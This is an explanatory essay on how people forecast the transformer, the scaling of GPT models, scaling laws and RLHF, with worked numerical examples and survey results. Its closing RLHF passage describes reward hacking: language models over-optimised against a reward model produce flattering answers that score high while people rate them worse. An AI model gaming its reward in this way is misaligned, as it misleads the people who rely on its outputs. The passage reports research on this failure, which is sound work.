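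RNNs also have trouble connecting words that are far apart. In the blog post *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017), who co-wrote the paper, gave the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the…". The bank is probably a riverbank if the last word is "river" and a financial one if it is "road". An RNN has to retain information about "bank" while processing every word in between before it can determine which meaning is right. Roughly speaking, the more steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn to make it.

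### Self-attention, step by step

The transformer compares every word in a sentence directly with every other word instead of keeping a running summary. The results determine how much each word contributes to the meaning of the others. This operation is called self-attention.

The network first turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector. It multiplies that vector by three sets of learned weights to get three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one word's query with another word's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. The value holds the information that the second word will contribute. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole calculation as:

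Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one row per word, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key.

As an example, we can work out a new vector for "bank" from the three words "river bank flooded". The numbers are invented, and each key has four entries. The query for "bank" is (1, 1, 0, 2).

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
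|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1.0, 0.0) |
| bank | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| flooded | (1, −1, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0.8, 0.0) |

The third column is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For "river" it is 1×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 + 2×1 = 4. The next column divides by the square root of the key's length. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score (7.39, 2.72 and 1.00) and dividing by the total, 11.11. The network then averages the values using these weights. The first entry of the result is 0.67 × 1.0 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.86, and the second is 0.12. If the first entry stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would have moved from an even split to mostly water. In a real network the entries rarely have such clear meanings.

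The division matters more with longer vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ, the number of entries in each vector. With the 64 entries that Vaswani and colleagues used, scores would typically be about 8 above or below zero, and softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one word. Small changes to the network would then barely alter the output, so the gradients used in training would be very small. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the typical score back to about 1 above or below zero.

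The computer does not need to finish the calculation for "river" before starting the one for "bank". It can therefore make all nine comparisons among the three words in a single matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do very fast.

Three additions turn this into a working translator. First, each layer runs eight such calculations, called heads, side by side so they can pick up different relationships. With only one head, the translation score fell by 0.9 points. Second, self-attention by itself ignores word order and would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike, so the network adds to each word a pattern of numbers that marks its position. Third, after each round of attention, a small ordinary network processes each word separately. The original transformer stacked six of these layers to read the source sentence and six more to write the translation.

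The transformer still produced translations one word at a time, because each new word depended on the ones before it. It saved time in training, where the correct translation was already known. The network could predict every word at once, as long as a mask kept each prediction from using later words.

### Steps and cost per layer

Vaswani and colleagues compared the two designs for a sentence of n words, with d numbers representing each word. Their figures are growth rates that omit constant factors.

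| Layer | Calculations | Steps that must follow one another | Longest path between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |

For a 50-word sentence with d = 512, the recurrent layer needs about 13.1 million calculations in 50 consecutive steps. Self-attention needs about 1.3 million, and the number of consecutive steps doesn't grow with the sentence. For a 5,000-word document, self-attention needs more calculations than the recurrent layer, 12.8 billion compared with 1.3 billion. The two are equal when the number of words, n, equals d. Sentences are short, so in translation the transformer needed fewer calculations and could do more of them at once. Vaswani and colleagues saw the problem with long texts and suggested letting each word attend only to its neighbours.

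### The translation results

Translation researchers score programs with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a program's word sequences match those in human translations. Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard datasets, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. They estimated the number of arithmetic operations used in training by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and each chip's assumed speed.

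| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Cost, German | Cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system (2016) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network (2017) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

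The base transformer beat every earlier system, including combinations of several networks, at translating into German after training for 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics chips. It used about a third as much computation as a single ConvS2S network. The big version trained for three and a half days. For German, it used as much computation as Google's older system, but for French it used about a sixth as much as that system and a fiftieth as much as the combined ConvS2S networks.

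The base transformer scored 38.1 on French, lower than every earlier system in the comparison. The big version, which had about three times as many weights and trained for three times as many steps, scored highest. In separate tests on German, cutting the network from six layers to two lowered the score by 2.1 points. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that bigger models were better, "as expected", and did not discuss the point further, though researchers later built a whole programme on it.

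The published scores also changed as the work went on. Vaswani and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French, while their entry on Google's publications page gives 28.4 and 41.0. Either French score beats any earlier single network but not the best combinations of networks. The first specialists to be impressed probably saw a lead in German of about one point rather than two.

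### Where the parts came from

By 2017, attention was about three years old. Early neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length and produced the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. Their attention mechanism let the network search the source sentence for the parts relevant to the next word of the translation. The resulting system roughly matched the best conventional systems from English to French. Other researchers soon added attention to their own networks, which, with few exceptions, remained recurrent.

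One exception was *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016), a Google paper on deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Its network relied on attention to match parts of the two sentences, and the basic version ignored word order. The network equalled or beat the best previous results with almost ten times fewer parameters (adjustable weights). Adding attention within each sentence improved it further. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the paper's four authors, then proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in translation.

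The 2016 paper by Parikh and colleagues was a good signal of the coming shift, but there was also good reason to discount it. They argued that matching up fragments is often enough for the task they studied. A translator has to produce a whole sentence in the right order, and a method that can ignore order seems likely to struggle with that.

Recurrent networks were also doing very well. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported about 60% fewer translation errors than Google's previous product on several popular language pairs, after roughly a week of training. Steven Levy's 2024 Wired history of the transformer paper, *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI*, describes skepticism about abandoning a design that worked this well. Uszkoreit's father, a noted computational linguist, was among the skeptics.

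Several groups had nonetheless noticed that recurrent networks used modern hardware inefficiently. By the spring of 2017 there were at least three convolutional designs meant to reduce sequential computation: the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S. These can process a whole sentence at once, but they need more layers to connect words that are further apart. ConvS2S had the best scores in the comparison above and came out in May, a month before the transformer. A well-informed observer that May might reasonably have predicted that convolutional networks would replace recurrent ones.

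Trends in chip design favoured models that could process a whole sentence at once, which was a reason to doubt recurrence but not to prefer attention over convolution. Google had announced its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2016. Like graphics chips, they work best on large batches of parallel arithmetic. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product attention partly because it could use existing fast code for matrix multiplication.

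### What the reviewers saw

"Attention Is All You Need" was submitted to NeurIPS (then NIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences, and its three reviews are public. They are unusually good evidence of what experts expected, because the reviewers wrote them in 2017, before anyone could know what would follow.

All three reviews of the transformer paper are favourable. The first reviewer in the record published by NeurIPS (2017) called the paper "a clear accept" and "already the talk of the community", and said many people were trying to reproduce the results. This reviewer had spent a lot of time reimplementing the system and found it fussy to train. A simple optimiser that worked for recurrent networks seemed to fail on the transformer. The reviewer considered none of the techniques "strikingly novel", but thought that getting the combination to work as well as a recurrent network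 was a major achievement. The reviewer also predicted that improvements of this kind would have a significant impact on language processing "almost instantly".

That forecast was right about the field and the timing. The second reviewer, who did find the design entirely new, asked for a test on long sentences. The paper claimed that short paths between distant words would help but included no direct test of this. The third reviewer wrote a short summary and hoped for a more detailed version. None of the three discussed possible uses for the transformer outside language processing.

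It would be unfair to hold that silence against the reviewers, since conferences ask them whether a paper is sound and worth publishing, and "Attention Is All You Need" was almost entirely about translation. The reviews still show that specialists needed very little persuading. They already believed in neural networks, used attention and trusted the benchmark. A few years earlier, by Krizhevsky and colleagues' account, reviewers at a vision conference had rejected LeCun's paper on a neural network because it gave no insight into design.

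Not all enthusiasts studied the transformer right away. In a March 2019 blog post, *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language Processing*, a researcher called it "perhaps the most groundbreaking result" of 2017 in deep learning, but had only just "finally" got round to studying the details, partly because a university course had set homework on them.

### What the authors and Google expected

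The authors expected more than the reviewers did. They ended the paper with plans to extend the transformer to images, audio and video, and in August 2017 Uszkoreit wrote that work on images and video had already begun. They had also tried the network on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. With little adaptation, it came close to the best of the specialised programs that researchers had developed over decades. In USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023), Ashish Vaswani recalled that from 2016 he had been looking for a single model that would combine all kinds of input, "just like the human brain". He said this after ChatGPT had succeeded, but it fits the plans written down in 2017.

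"Attention Is All You Need" does not suggest that the most important use of the transformer would be to train a very large one on ordinary text and then ask it to do many different jobs. Noam Shazeer seems to have seen this earlier than most. According to Levy, he wrote to Google's executives proposing that the company abandon its search index, the catalogue of web pages behind its main product, and train a huge transformer instead. His co-author Łukasz Kaiser thought the idea ridiculous at the time, and it was far from the mainstream. When researchers published a proposal to replace the index with a language model some years later, a commentary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI noted that such an idea "was not really on the table until very recently".

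At least one group outside Google, OpenAI, reacted quickly. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, had left Google to help found it. In an interview with The Atlantic, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How Google gave the key breakthrough technology for ChatGPT to OpenAI* (2023), he recalled OpenAI's response on the day the paper came out as "That is the thing". This memory too is influenced by OpenAI's later success. But OpenAI released its first GPT model, a language model built on the transformer, the following year, and that quick change of direction is better evidence than the quotation.

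Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Levy that he didn't think anyone at Google had realised what the paper meant. Uszkoreit disagreed. He said the team could plainly see what transformers might do, and that Google could have had something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about the same time or earlier. He was puzzled that the company had not acted on what its researchers saw.

Google's leaders have since given evidence for both sides. Co-founder Sergey Brin conceded much of Altman's point in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He said Google "didn't take it all that seriously", did not invest enough in computing power to scale up the transformer, and was afraid to release chatbots because they say dumb things. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that people misunderstand the story. He said the team had set out to improve translation,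 and Google soon used transformers in its search engine, where they produced some of that period's biggest gains in quality. Google also had an internal chatbot, LaMDA, which Pichai described as an early version of ChatGPT, but he thought the version he saw was too toxic to release.

Brin and Pichai both have reputations to protect, but their accounts are compatible. Google recognised that the transformer could improve its existing products and adopted it, but was slower to invest in new ones, even though some of its researchers were urging it to. Altman's "anyone" is therefore too strong, though he has a fair case against the people who controlled the budget.

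### How much of the shift people foresaw

Experts were mostly quick to recognize the shift to transformers but did little to predict it. Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast before June 2017 that attention would replace recurrence. The large 2016 survey of AI researchers asked when machines would reach various abilities, not which network design would get them there.

Specialists correctly judged the transformer's direction as soon as they saw the results, and "Attention Is All You Need" was also right about images and sound. The paper's explanation for the transformer's success has held up too. The transformer trained faster because it could use parallel hardware, an advantage that became more valuable as models grew. Shazeer has been modest about how much depended on the design. At a 2024 reunion of the paper's authors hosted by NVIDIA, he compared recurrent networks to steam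 engines and transformers to internal combustion, saying the industrial revolution could have continued with steam, only much less comfortably. If he is right, someone who forecast the power of large language models without foreseeing the transformer would still have predicted the more important development.

Timing was the easiest thing to predict, because so little time passed before the transformer had an effect. The first reviewer expected it to affect language research almost immediately, and it did. People were worst at predicting the consequences. Most of those who praised the transformer in 2017 were praising it as a translation system and had no obvious reason to think about search engines, chatbots or computer programming.

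### No money to follow

Deep learning research before 2012 left a record of grants, including those from CIFAR's neural-network programme and DARPA, but there is almost no such record for the transformer. The work took place inside Google, and the paper's acknowledgements list colleagues but no outside funder. It also did not need a noticeably large budget. The longest training run for translation took three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, although the team also built and tested many variants.

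An outsider could have seen that Google was spending heavily on data centres and its own chips (TPUs), but this was a sign of confidence in neural networks generally. Brin says the company had started on TPUs several years before the transformer existed, and Pichai says speech recognition prompted them. The paper itself, the transformer's scores on a public benchmark, and the code were more useful signals, and all were freely available. Google released the code so that anyone could train a transformer with a few commands.

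Investors put in money after the shift had already happened. Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot company, and criticised Google for being too cautious. In 2024, according to Fast Company, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's software and bring him back.

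## Training ever larger language models, 2018 to 2022

In the third shift, researchers kept the transformer's design almost unchanged and made the network much larger. Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI trained the language models GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, the last with more than a thousand times as many parameters as the first. More people foresaw this shift than had foreseen the transformer, and some had published measurements to support their view. Yet in 2022 most language researchers still thought the field was paying too much attention to scale.

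### One model for many tasks

Until about 2018, developers usually trained a separate network for each task, such as answering questions or sorting complaints, and each network needed its own set of labelled examples. Pretraining removes most of the need for labels. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, so the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. DARPA had hoped for learning without labels in 2009, but its intended application was drone video.

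To predict text well, a model has to learn more than grammar. A model that can correctly continue "The capital of France is" has learned a fact, and one that can correctly continue "48 plus 76 is" has learned some arithmetic. OpenAI's researchers suspected that a model would learn many tasks as a by-product of predicting text. They turned out to be right, and this was a shift in its own right, because people could get a single model to translate, add or answer quiz questions by describing the task in words.

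Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled examples of each task. It beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 datasets. Without pretraining, the same network's average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network lowered the score by only 5.6 points, so pretraining mattered more than the transformer design.

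A smaller experiment in the same paper was a better clue to what came next. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-1 on a few tasks before fine-tuning. To find out whether a sentence was favourable, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Its scores on these tasks rose steadily during pretraining.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes its training text as 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages, chosen from links that Reddit users had shared and approved of. This time the researchers did no fine-tuning, but GPT-2 still scored 63% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, beating the previous record of 59%. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues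 (2019) reported that it had the best results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. They also found that it still underfitted its training text, a sign that a larger model would do better.

GPT-2 was much worse at tasks people might pay for. It correctly answered about 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. A reader in 2019 could reasonably have seen it as a good text generator with a few curious side effects.

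*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Users could show it a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, a method known as few-shot learning. Given "sea = mer, dog = chien, bread =", for instance, a model can infer that the task is translation into French and continue with "pain". The examples don't change the model's weights, so it can switch to a different task straight away.

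| Model | Parameters | How it took on a new task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | About 0.1 billion | Further training on labelled examples | Best on 9 of 12 datasets |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | A written prompt | 63% on LAMBADA, 4% on Natural Questions |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | A prompt with, typically, 10 to 100 examples | 86% on LAMBADA, 30% on Natural Questions |

GPT-3's results were uneven. On the trivia test TriviaQA it scored 71.2%, compared with 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look things up. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a fine-tuned Google model from 2018, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could not spell words backwards.

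*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers who discussed GPT-3 at a workshop found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. AlexNet had needed two gaming graphics cards, but one researcher compared work on large language models to particle-accelerator experiments, which need large teams with varied skills.

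### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates a model's error to its size, data or computing power. For language models, the error is usually the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. If the model gave that token a 10% chance, the loss for that token is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. At 20%, it is 1.61.

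Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu published an early and unusually broad study of this kind, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, in December 2017. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing shares of the available data, using about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in data cut it by the same percentage. Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not increase that percentage.

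Some curves were much steeper than others. In speech recognition the exponent was about 0.30, so ten times the data halved the error. For models that predicted words it was about 0.066, so ten times the data cut the loss by only 14%. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. Someone could have read this as a reason either to collect the data or to work on something else.

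In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the formulas for transformers. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they found:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

L is the loss, and N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size. In the example above, this would raise the probability of the right token from about 10% to about 20%.

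The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, so the much larger GPT-3 tested whether the approach would keep working. Brown and colleagues found that the loss kept following a power law, with only small deviations, as they increased computing power by another factor of 100. Few other forecasts in this history were as precise or could be checked as quickly.

### The Chinchilla correction

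Kaplan and colleagues also used their formulas to advise developers on how to use more computing power, but this advice proved less reliable. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote, and OpenAI followed this advice when it trained GPT-3.

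In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used the same amount of computing power.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens calculations, or about 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same number of calculations would have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. By this estimate, GPT-3 was more than three times too large for the amount of computation used to train it.

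The Baidu study by Hestness and colleagues had already pointed in this direction, finding that the best model size grew more slowly than the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their own result was the opposite, so the disagreement was in print two years before Chinchilla. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, since Baidu's looked for the best model for each dataset without fixing a computing budget. Researchers were still working on the conflict between the two later laws in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

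### Loss and abilities

These formulas don't predict what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this before GPT-3 existed. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without revealing the inventions behind it, and warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

GPT-3's arithmetic is a good example. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes. By the formula, going from the second largest, with 13 billion parameters, to the largest, with 175 billion, should cut the loss by about 18%. Accuracy rose from about half to 100% on two-digit additions, and from less than 10% to 80% on three-digit ones. The largest model had probably not memorised the answers, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test appeared in its training text.

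Part of the jump may come from the scoring, which counted an answer only if every digit was right. If a model gets each of three digits right 45% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 9% of the time. At 93% per digit, it gets 80%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring explains many apparently sudden abilities. That makes the jump less mysterious, but for someone who needs correct sums, the models still went from useless to fairly good. Other abilities, including GPT-3's knowledge of trivia, grew smoothly.

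The formulas don't show when a model will reach a given loss either, because that depends on when somebody pays to train it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, estimated that the largest language models were growing about tenfold a year, while chips took about four years to improve tenfold. At those rates, models would grow 10,000-fold in four years. Developers would have to make up the difference with many more chips, longer training and better software, and the formulas couldn't predict whether they would be willing to do so.

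There is also still no accepted explanation for the shape of the curves. In October 2026, Enoch and Dohmatob wrote in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* that explanations from first principles remain limited even in simple settings. They derived curves of the right form for a toy model, and suggested that the cause may lie in the statistics of language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Larry Jackel lost his 1995 bet that there would be a theory of large neural networks by 2000, and there is still no complete one.

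### Early bets on scale

Ilya Sutskever had bet on scale the longest. He co-wrote the AlexNet paper, which forecast that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve its results, and then all three GPT papers. Dario Amodei came to the idea through speech recognition. He was the lead author of a 2016 Baidu paper, and Hestness and colleagues noted that its speech recognition errors fell along a power law as the training data grew. He later moved to OpenAI, where he guided the work on scaling laws.

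Both men signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, which contains the clearest forecast from before GPT-3. It argued that answering questions, translating and summarising are all parts of the general problem of predicting text, so "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". It added that others had published similar hypotheses. The forecast gave no date or numbers, but it was right about the direction, and its reasoning has held up reasonably well.

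OpenAI also guessed the consequences well. Almost four years before ChatGPT, it listed writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, misleading news articles and automated spam among the likely uses of such models. The reviewers of the transformer paper had not looked beyond language research.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after GPT-2 and six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their formula. The two companies said they would build AI supercomputers on Microsoft's cloud service, with the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on a Microsoft cluster. In a June 2019 email, made public through a US antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told his chief executive and Bill Gates that he was very worried about how far the company had fallen behind Google in training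 large models. The email shows that Microsoft took scale seriously, though perhaps more because Google did than because of its own forecast.

Other companies were scaling up too. By early 2020 Nvidia had trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. These sizes were published, so anyone could have plotted them. OpenAI stood out because it trained a model ten times the size of the largest of these, and it had a fitted curve suggesting that the money would not be wasted.

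### How the sceptics' arguments fared

The sceptics included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, who co-wrote *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020). The paper came out that April, a month before GPT-3.

One of Bisk and colleagues' arguments was that larger models brought diminishing returns. Microsoft's model had twice as many parameters as Nvidia's but scored only 1.5 points higher on LAMBADA. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this line in the GPT-3 paper and responded that GPT-3 scored 8 points higher without examples and 18 points higher with them. A sizeable minority of LAMBADA's passages were in GPT-3's training text, but Brown and colleagues estimated that this made almost no difference.

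The sceptics were right that returns diminish. Under the scaling law, each further 16% cut in the loss takes ten times as many parameters. But they underestimated how useful a small cut in the loss could be.

Bisk and colleagues mainly argued that people understand one another because they share experience of a physical and social world, which text alone can't provide. This argument has been a poor guide to what language models would be able to do. By 2026, models that had learned mostly from text could write long programs and prove new theorems. It is harder to settle whether the argument is right about what it means to understand language. Developers have also followed part of the advice by training many recent models on images and sound as well as text.

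Others objected that children learn language from far fewer words, which is still true. At about 0.7 words per token, GPT-3's training text came to some 210 billion words, which would take a person about 1,600 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Researchers were still debating the comparison in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), where several commentators pointed out that a child's experience is richer than internet text, though it contains fewer words. The difference is a good reason to think that better learning methods exist, but it was never a strong reason to expect the existing one to stop improving.

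Doubts about cost were partly right. If language models had kept growing tenfold each year, they would have passed a quadrillion parameters by 2024, and nobody has announced a model close to that size. But Chinchilla showed that developers could make progress without such growth by using more of their computing power to train models on more data. Some researchers also expected that models would need new algorithms as well as scale to do mathematics, though according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, scores on a hard mathematics test rose much faster than forecasters had expected.

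The sceptics' argument that has held up best is that pretraining alone was not enough. Developers later added training on human feedback and then reinforcement learning for reasoning. But both methods start from a large pretrained model, so anyone who ignored scale in 2020 would have been badly prepared for either.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

The best record of what the wider field thought is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT, researchers said whether they agreed with about 30 statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

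The survey was completed by 480 people. The published percentages cover the 327 who had co-written at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals since 2019, about 5% of everyone who qualified. The percentages leave out the few who called a statement ill-posed or didn't take a side.

Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that scaling up established techniques, with the computing power and data that might become available this century, would be enough to solve in practice "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed, while respondents guessed on average that 47% would, the largest such gap in the survey.

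| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

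Half of the respondents thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar. When Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% chose better formulation of problems and tasks, more than chose any other answer. Respondents had expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer. About 30% foresaw an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak.

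The sample was not fully representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and few researchers from Asia took part. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. People who felt strongly about these arguments may also have been more willing to answer. These biases could have shifted the 17% somewhat, but they seem unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

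Respondents, who were experts guessing their own colleagues' views, estimated support for scaling at nearly three times its real level. About five in six rejected the claim. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the newest large models did not reflect what most researchers thought. An outsider judging the field by that discussion in 2022 would have thought it evenly split. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average. A reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary by one of the survey's authors, commented that they too had expected more support for scaling.

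The rapid improvement in language models over the next few years does not show that the five in six were wrong, because the statement was a very strong one. It covered "any important" problem, allowed only existing techniques and set a deadline of 2100. Someone could have expected scale to produce most of the progress for decades and still disagreed with it. In the same survey, 57% of respondents said that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. The complaint about too much focus on scale is a view about priorities, and a university researcher might hold it because they expected companies to scale up anyway.

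Later progress doesn't settle the question either, because it is unclear whether a reasoning model counts as a scaled-up version of a technique that existed in 2022. Respondents also did not give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Some of their other answers will be easier to check. For example, 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would be clearly inspired by specific results from the previous 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to fit that description.

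## Assistants trained on human feedback, 2017 to 2022

GPT-3 could do many things, but it often failed to do what a user asked. When researchers at OpenAI asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments. This was a reasonable prediction of text, since one writing exercise often follows another on a web page. In the fourth shift, developers trained such models further so that they would carry out requests. The main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came largely from AI safety researchers, who used it in 2017 to train systems to play video games. Yet ChatGPT's success in 2022 surprised the people who built it.

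### How people's choices become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score (the reward), and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the game's own score, but no formula measures how helpful an explanation is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead gets the score from a second network, the reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would choose.

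For a language model, developers usually begin by fine-tuning on good answers that people have written. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a paid worker, or labeller, picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because people found them much easier to make consistently than marks on a scale. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Its loss on one comparison is:

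loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the labeller preferred, and r₂ is the score of the other answer. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer the first answer.

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the reward model scores a clear answer 1.5 and a rambling one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the clear answer is σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeller picks the clear answer and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeller picks the rambling one. Training shifts the two scores more in the second case. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one will win.

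In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so people judge only a small fraction of what the model writes.

The reward model is an imperfect copy of the labellers, however, and enough training against it will produce answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

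R = r − β ln(π / π₀)

In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start has a penalty of 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30, leaving 1.70. A flattering answer that scores 2.5 but has become a million times as likely has a penalty of 1.38, leaving 1.12.

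Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured the effect of too weak a penalty. A little training against the reward model produced summaries that people liked better. With more training, the predicted scores kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell. Eventually the reward model tended to favour the summaries that people liked less.

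### From backflips to summaries

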